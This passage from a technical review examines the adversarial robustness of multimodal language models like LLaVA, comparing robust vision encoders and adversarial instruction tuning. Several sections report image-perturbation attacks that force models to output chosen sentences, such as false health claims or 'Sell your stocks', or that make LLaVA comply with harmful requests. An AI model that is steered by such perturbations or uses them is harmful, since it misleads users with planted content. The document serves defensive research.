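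LLaVA might not make the same choices as its vision encoder if someone showed it three images and asked which two looked most alike, because its answer would also depend on how the language model processes the image tokens. The gradient of an answer depends on that processing too.

### The gradient of an answer

Let h(x) be the vectors that the encoder outputs for an image x, P the projection, z = P(h(x)) the image tokens, and ℓ the log-probability of a particular answer. The chain rule gives

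$$\nabla_x\ell=J_h^{\top}\,J_P^{\top}\,\nabla_z\ell.$$

The matrix $J_h$ contains the rate at which each of the encoder's output values changes with each pixel value, and $J_P$ does the same for the projection. The last factor, $\nabla_z\ell$, is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with each value in the image tokens. If ‖J‖ is the most that a matrix J can stretch a vector, then

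$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2\le\|J_h\|\,\|J_P\|\,\|\nabla_z\ell\|_2.$$

Training a robust encoder reduces $J_h$ and has no direct effect on the other two factors. This is a good reason to expect the whole model to be harder to attack, but not a guarantee, because a sensitive language model can amplify a small change in the image tokens.

To see what the gradient looks like, one can combine the projection and the language model into a list of weights, $w=J_P^{\top}\nabla_z\ell$. The gradient is then

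$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_k w_k\nabla_x h_k,$$

a weighted sum of the gradients of the encoder's individual output values. The encoder determines which patterns are available, and the rest of the model determines how to mix them.

Suppose two of the encoder's output values respond to a dog's head. Both gradients contain the same dog-shaped pattern, which has length 1, and each also contains its own noise. The noise in each gradient has length 10 in an ordinary encoder and 0.5 in a robust one, and the two noise patterns are at right angles.

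| Weights | Length of the dog-shaped part | Noise, ordinary encoder | Noise, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 14.1 | 0.71 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0.71 |

With the ordinary encoder, noise hides the dog whatever the weights are. With the robust encoder, the dog is visible if the weights have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the two dog patterns cancel and only noise remains. A robust encoder may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for recognisable gradients.

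In CLIP, the weights come from the caption's embedding, which contrastive training has aligned with the embeddings of matching images. In a multimodal language model, they come from a network with billions of parameters, and ordinary training doesn't limit how that network responds to slightly unusual image tokens. Adversarial training of the whole model would limit this. Training against l-infinity perturbations penalises the l1 norm of the entire product, including the language model's part, by the same first-order argument that applies to classifiers.

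### Training one output and using another

FARE and TeCoA compute their training loss only on the class token, the encoder's summary vector of the image. LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer instead, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the image features that reach the language model.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the last layer averages one number from each of two patches. If the numbers are 1.0 and 0.6, the summary is 0.8. An attack that changes them to 1.5 and 0.1 leaves the summary at 0.8, so FARE's loss stays at zero, although LLaVA receives two very different numbers. An encoder could also become robust only in its last layer, by learning to ignore fragile values there, and LLaVA would then gain no robustness.

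Neither problem seems severe in practice, because LLaVA becomes much more robust with these encoders. This is probably because the class token depends on the patch vectors through many shared layers, and it is easier to suppress a fragile feature early in the network than to make its effects cancel at the end. The mismatch may still explain some of the lost performance on clean images. FARE keeps the class token close to its original position, but the patch vectors can drift from the values LLaVA's projection was trained on. Measuring that drift directly would show how much it matters.

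### Captions and answers under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without retraining the rest of either model. They measured accuracy on questions about images and scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches several human-written captions of the same image and can exceed 100. Their attack changed the image to make the correct caption or answer less likely, and they spent the most computing time on images that resisted the first attempts. The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs.

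| Encoder | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, 4/255 | LLaVA questions, clean | LLaVA questions, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo captions, clean | OpenFlamingo captions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 1.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 73.5 | 21.2 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 79.1 | 19.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 66.9 | 21.6 |
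| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 74.1 | 22.8 |

An encoder's robustness carries over only partly to the multimodal model that uses it. With FARE-4, LLaVA keeps 40% of its clean captioning score under attack, and OpenFlamingo keeps 31%. FARE-4 does better than TeCoA-4 on clean images in both models, as expected, since FARE is designed to preserve CLIP's embeddings.

Targeted attacks, which try to make the model output an exact sentence, are harder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences, including false health claims and a link to a website, on 25 images each. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 images with ordinary CLIP, five with TeCoA-2, three with FARE-2 and none with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate against TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 is probably below about 2% for each.

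This protection is weaker at 16/255. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test at that size with ten images per sentence, the attack succeeded on 65% of images with FARE-4 and 27% with TeCoA-4. Captions can also be wrong when the attack fails. At 4/255, no attack on either encoder succeeded, but some captions described the wrong object, and the average CIDEr was 80 with FARE-4 and 65 with TeCoA-4.

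Robust encoders also helped against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when its encoder was ordinary CLIP and 13 when it was FARE-4. Attacks raised these numbers to 24 and 15 at 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary because stronger attacks may follow.

### Where the perturbation does its damage

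The best evidence that these attacks work mainly through the encoder is that they transfer between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which have different language models and different connections to the encoder. Perturbations optimised against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered OpenFlamingo's captioning score from 79.7 to 8.3, and perturbations optimised against OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's from 115.5 to 25.5. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave the target model a FARE-4 encoder, the same perturbations had little effect. OpenFlamingo scored 75.7 and LLaVA scored 108.8.

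In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared the image tokens of clean and attacked photographs after the projection, just before they enter the language model. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with their most robust model. So in ordinary LLaVA, the language model receives image tokens that the attack has already badly distorted.

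They also found that adding random noise to an attacked image before encoding it raised the similarity for ordinary CLIP from 0.53 to 0.71 and greatly improved the captions. The improvement held against an attacker who averaged over many noisy copies, but not against one with full knowledge of the defence. This result is weaker evidence about the encoder, because noise disturbs the perturbation in the image and could help wherever in the model the damage occurs.

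### Comparing results between papers

LLaVA's score with a FARE-4 encoder varies widely from paper to paper. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) is a further source and shares several authors with the 2026 study. The table gives COCO captioning scores at 4/255.

| Source | Ordinary CLIP | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust-LLaVA* | 3.6 | 35.1 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 3.1 | 40.9 |
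| Wang and colleagues | 4.4 | 52.8 |
| Malik, Naseer and Khan, single attack | 12.9 | 67.2 |
| Hossain and Imteaj | 13.5 | 83.5 |

The range from 35 to 84 is too wide to be explained by random sampling of 500 images. FARE-4 scores highest in the evaluation where ordinary CLIP also keeps the largest share of its score, which suggests that the attacks differ in strength. The 2026 figure comes from one run of APGD against one reference caption, using a FARE encoder with a higher resolution. Therefore, only comparisons within a paper are meaningful.

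Such comparisons don't consistently support Sim-CLIP, the variant of FARE that uses cosine similarity. Hossain and Imteaj reported that Sim-CLIP-4 beat FARE-4 on these captions by 6.8 points under attack and 2.9 points on clean images. This advantage did not appear in *Robust-LLaVA*, where the two were level under attack at 4/255 and Sim-CLIP-4 was ten points worse on clean images. Sim-CLIP-4 did, however, score three points higher than FARE-4 on general questions under attack.

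### Delta-LLaVA and adversarial instruction tuning

FARE's features have to stay close to CLIP's because the rest of LLaVA was trained on CLIP's features. Training LLaVA on top of a robust encoder removes this constraint. Wang and colleagues did this with Delta-CLIP, their encoder trained adversarially from scratch, and called the result Delta-LLaVA.

They then made the second stage of LLaVA's training adversarial too. For each training image, PGD searches for the allowed perturbation that makes the correct next tokens least likely, and training raises the probability of those tokens on the perturbed image. They call the resulting model Delta-squared-LLaVA, because its training has two layers of defence. One version used a radius of 4/255 with three attack steps, and the other used 8/255 with five. TextVQA, in the table, consists of questions that require reading text in a photograph.

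| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Delta-LLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 17.7 |
| Delta-squared-LLaVA, 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 19.4 |
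| Delta-squared-LLaVA, 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 22.5 |

Delta-LLaVA keeps 83% of its captioning score at a perturbation radius of 4/255, compared with 49% for FARE-4, and loses almost nothing on clean images. Most of the gain therefore comes from the encoder and from training LLaVA to use it. Adversarial instruction tuning adds a few points at 4/255 and more at larger radii, particularly on VQAv2, where it raised accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%.

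Targeted attacks at 16/255 show the same pattern more clearly. They succeeded on 55% of images with Delta-LLaVA, not much less than with FARE-4, but on only 3% with the Delta-squared version trained at 8/255. At this radius, an attacker can still influence a robust encoder's image tokens enough to succeed often, so making the language model less sensitive as well helps. Each rate comes from only 60 images, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

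### Starting from ordinary CLIP

Adversarial instruction tuning, which trains the whole model against attacks, performed poorly as a substitute for a robust encoder in two experiments. Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and reported only that the model completely collapsed. In a similar experiment by Malik and colleagues with a frozen encoder, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%.

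The model also became slightly easier to attack after the adversarial tuning. At 4/255, its COCO captioning score under a single attack fell from 12.9 to 4.1. It must still have been using the image, because a model that ignored its image tokens would have scored the same with and without the attack.

The chain rule suggests why this fails. With the encoder frozen, training can't change $J_h$, so an attack can still move the encoder's output far. Training can only make the projection and language model less sensitive to the features the attack moves, and those features probably also carry most of the useful information. Freezing the encoder can't fully explain the failure, though, because Wang and colleagues trained theirs at a twentieth of the usual learning rate and their model still collapsed.

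The two groups also differ on whether to keep training an encoder that is already robust. Wang and colleagues trained it further and saw gains, but they didn't test a frozen encoder, which might have done better. In the 2026 study, the average captioning score under the strongest attack was 43.5 with the encoder frozen and 35.1 when it was trained further. Further training also changes the encoder, so measurements of Delta-CLIP's gradients or similarity judgements might not apply to the encoder in Delta-squared-LLaVA.

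### Choosing an encoder with a linear map

Training LLaVA on each candidate encoder is expensive. Malik and colleagues therefore propose a quick test to predict which robust encoders will work. They freeze the candidate encoder $\phi_r$ and CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$, and train a linear map W on ImageNet photographs to minimise

$$1-\cos\left(\phi_c(x),W\phi_r(x)\right).$$

The algorithm in their appendix minimises the squared distance instead, as does the 2025 paper. If a linear map can turn the candidate's features into CLIP's, one can classify images with CLIP's caption embeddings. The test measures this classifier's accuracy under a ten-step attack at 1/255. They call this "alignment", meaning agreement with CLIP's features, and it involves no human judgements.

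Two encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well. Both were adversarially trained on billions of captioned web images and then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did much worse. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA on some of these encoders and on two versions without the ImageNet fine-tuning, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H. The table shows averages over two captioning sets and four question sets under the stronger attack, which uses several reference answers, at 8/255.

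| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The encoders ranked in the same order in the linear test as in LLaVA, but only AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G and the ViT-B/16 clearly went through both. AdvXL's pretraining also used CLIP's text encoder, so it is unsurprising that a linear map can connect its features to CLIP's. The test looks useful for ruling out poor candidates, but three encoders aren't enough to show that it can rank good ones.

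AdvXLCLIP-L is more useful than Delta-CLIP for comparison with FARE-4, because it has the same network size as FARE-4 (ViT-L/14) and the same image resolution in this study (336 pixels). Those two factors can't explain its lead over FARE-4, though they might explain Delta-CLIP's. The lead could still come from AdvXLCLIP-L's training data or from the retraining of LLaVA. Separating these explanations would require training LLaVA on a FARE encoder in the same way.

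Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images with text matters more than scale alone. Their evidence is the poor result for the ViT-B/16, but this network is smaller than the others and was trained on far less data. A fairer test would use a large encoder trained adversarially on billions of images without captions.

Adding adversarial instruction tuning to AdvXLCLIP-L raised its scores under attack to 43.5 for captioning and 30.2% for question answering. The loss on clean images is somewhat larger than the paper suggests. The average clean captioning score after tuning is 92.1 in the paper's text, but the two scores in its table, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8.

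### Readable text in the perturbations

These results all concern robustness, but a model can be robust without its gradients resembling anything recognisable. The most direct sign of perceptual alignment in a multimodal language model is an incidental observation by Wang and colleagues. When they optimised image perturbations to make Delta-squared-LLaVA output a particular sentence, parts of that sentence seemed to appear in the image as visible writing.

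This fits the earlier findings on CLIP. Images that CLIPAG generated from captions sometimes contained words from the caption, and large-radius perturbations of images for robust classifiers made them look like another class. Faint noise no longer works in these cases, so the optimisation has to make a change that people can also see. When the target is a sentence, an obvious change is to write its words in the image. Because the gradient came from the language model's output, this is also some evidence that the language model can combine the encoder's patterns in a recognisable way.

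The evidence is very limited. It consists of one figure of examples, all for the sentence "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." Wang and colleagues describe the effect at a radius of 16/255 and only as partial text. They don't report how many images showed it, and they didn't test whether people or a text-recognition program could read the text.

The perturbation's visibility also depends on the attack radius. At 16/255, the attack can make a letter 32 intensity levels brighter than its background, about an eighth of the full range. At 4/255, the difference is at most 8 levels, which would be hard to see in most photographs. A large radius isn't enough by itself, since Wang and colleagues found that perturbations against ordinary CLIP became only slightly more noticeable as the radius grew.

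The writing usually didn't have the intended effect. For this sentence at 16/255, the attack succeeded on all ten images with Delta-LLaVA, on three with the Delta-squared model trained at 4/255, and on none with the one trained at 8/255. Comparing the perturbations for these models would help show whether the writing depends only on the robust encoder or also needs adversarial instruction tuning. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE-4 described an attacked photograph of a parked motorcycle as "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road". This model may also have recognized part of the target as writing, or the attack may only have made words beginning with "Sell" more likely.

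A better experiment would use many target sentences and randomly chosen photographs, and ask people who don't know the targets to write down any words they can see. It would also include targets that describe objects, such as "a dog on a beach". If optimising for that target produced something that looked like a dog, it would be much stronger evidence than visible text, because copying a sentence into an image requires only that the model can read.

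### Generating images from the language model's output

*MIMIC* (Jain and Stergiou, 2025) starts from noise and optimises the whole image to make the language model in a multimodal system name something. It uses ordinary multimodal models built on four language models. It prompts the model to say which of two things the image shows, such as a tiger or a dog, then changes the pixels to raise the probability of the answer "tiger".

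Besides raising that probability, their method uses a second loss to match the average and spread of the encoder's features in every layer to those of real tiger photographs. Further terms encourage smooth colours and discourage visible patch boundaries. Jain and Stergiou tested these parts separately on 1,000 target words. The table shows results for the two models built on Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5. CLIPScore is again an average image-text similarity.

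| Objective | Vicuna-7B, FID | Vicuna-7B, CLIPScore | Vicuna-13B, FID | Vicuna-13B, CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability only | 404.5 | 21.4 | 389.5 | 22.4 |
| With matched features | 326.8 | 27.6 | 277.6 | 25.9 |
| Full method | 162.9 | 29.2 | 145.2 | 32.5 |

Images made with the answer's probability as the only objective are extremely unrealistic and barely match their targets. Their CLIPScores are close to the scores of pure noise under ordinary CLIP in Ganz and Elad's editing test, although the texts and perhaps the CLIP model were different. The reported Inception Score of 0.95 for Vicuna-13B must be a mistake because this score can't fall below 1. The other measures all rank the three objectives in the same order.

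The full method produces recognisable birds, libraries and hourglasses, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from the language model. The matched features come from real photographs of the target, so they would push the image towards a tiger even if the language model had learned nothing about tigers. As with images from ordinary CLIP, the added assumptions account for much of the result.

A robust encoder would change the part of the gradient that now contains most of the noise. One could test this by optimising images only for the answer's probability, first with ordinary CLIP in LLaVA and then with FARE, and asking people to name what they see. If people could recognise the FARE images, the language model's weights would be good enough for this purpose. If the images were still noise, the language model would be the likely obstacle, and the same test on Delta-squared-LLaVA could show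 whether adversarial instruction tuning removes it.

The question should be open-ended. If the only options are tiger and dog, the model may correctly choose tiger just because the image looks slightly like a tiger or slightly unlike a dog. The studies of robust encoders in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo described here report scores for captions, answers and attacks, but don't show input gradients or images optimised from noise. *MIMIC* didn't include a robust encoder, so none of this work includes the experiment.

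### Hallucination and fine detail

Tests on clean images show what visual information a language model can still get from a robust encoder. POPE tests for hallucination with questions about whether a named object is in the picture. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 67%. ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues, all in percent.

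| Model | Image size in pixels | POPE | TextVQA | VQAv2 | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 336 | 85.9 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA-4 | 224 | 75.0 | 20.4 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| LLaVA, FARE-4 | 224 | 77.8 | 27.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Delta-LLaVA | 336 | 84.8 | 45.1 | 75.9 | 68.0 |
| Delta-squared-LLaVA, 8/255 | 336 | 83.0 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 67.0 |

LLaVA makes many more mistakes about which objects are present when it uses TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 as its vision encoder. In one example, both versions missed two red traffic lights, and in another, both reported a bench in a park that had none. The second error suggests that the language model fills in what usually appears in such a scene when the image tokens contain too little information.

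Wang and colleagues suggest that low resolution may be part of the cause, since the TeCoA and FARE encoders process smaller images. But the FARE encoder in the 2026 study also works at 336 pixels, and its POPE score was 77.1%, still nine points below ordinary CLIP's, so resolution explains little of the hallucination. It explains more of the difficulty with reading text. FARE-4 lost 19 points on TextVQA in the table above, but 12 points in the 2026 study and about 10 in the comparison by Schlarmann and colleagues, both of which tested the two encoders at the same resolution.

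LLaVA's score on science questions fell only slightly with FARE-4, from 64.5% to 62.3%, and Schlarmann and colleagues concluded that the model's ability to reason was intact. That may be true, but a language model can answer some science questions without the image. Testing LLaVA on the same questions with the images removed would show how much of the score depends on the encoder.

Delta-LLaVA scores within about a point of ordinary LLaVA on POPE, TextVQA and VQAv2, so a model can be robust at 4/255 and still read text and detect objects about as well as usual. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 lowers Delta-LLaVA's score by six points on TextVQA but by fewer than two on POPE, so it seems to affect small details more than whole objects. In the 2026 study, adversarial tuning at 4/255 raised the POPE score from 83.4% to 84.8%.

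The AdvXL encoders give the clearest indication of where detail is lost. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on both AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H, which they describe as the same encoder without the final adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked at 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 17.8 |
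| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0 | 8.1 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet halved the model's ability to read text and made its answers less robust. This supports the view that forgetting, rather than robustness itself, causes most of the damage in fine-tuned encoders. Predicting ImageNet's labels never requires reading, so an encoder can lose that ability without increasing its training loss.

Retraining the language model didn't make up for the loss in text reading. LLaVA was trained on AdvXL-H's features from the start, yet it read text less well than LLaVA with FARE-4, which received no such training and scored 31.0%. If the features had still contained the necessary detail in a different form, the projection and language model should have recovered at least some of it. The encoder had probably discarded most of it.
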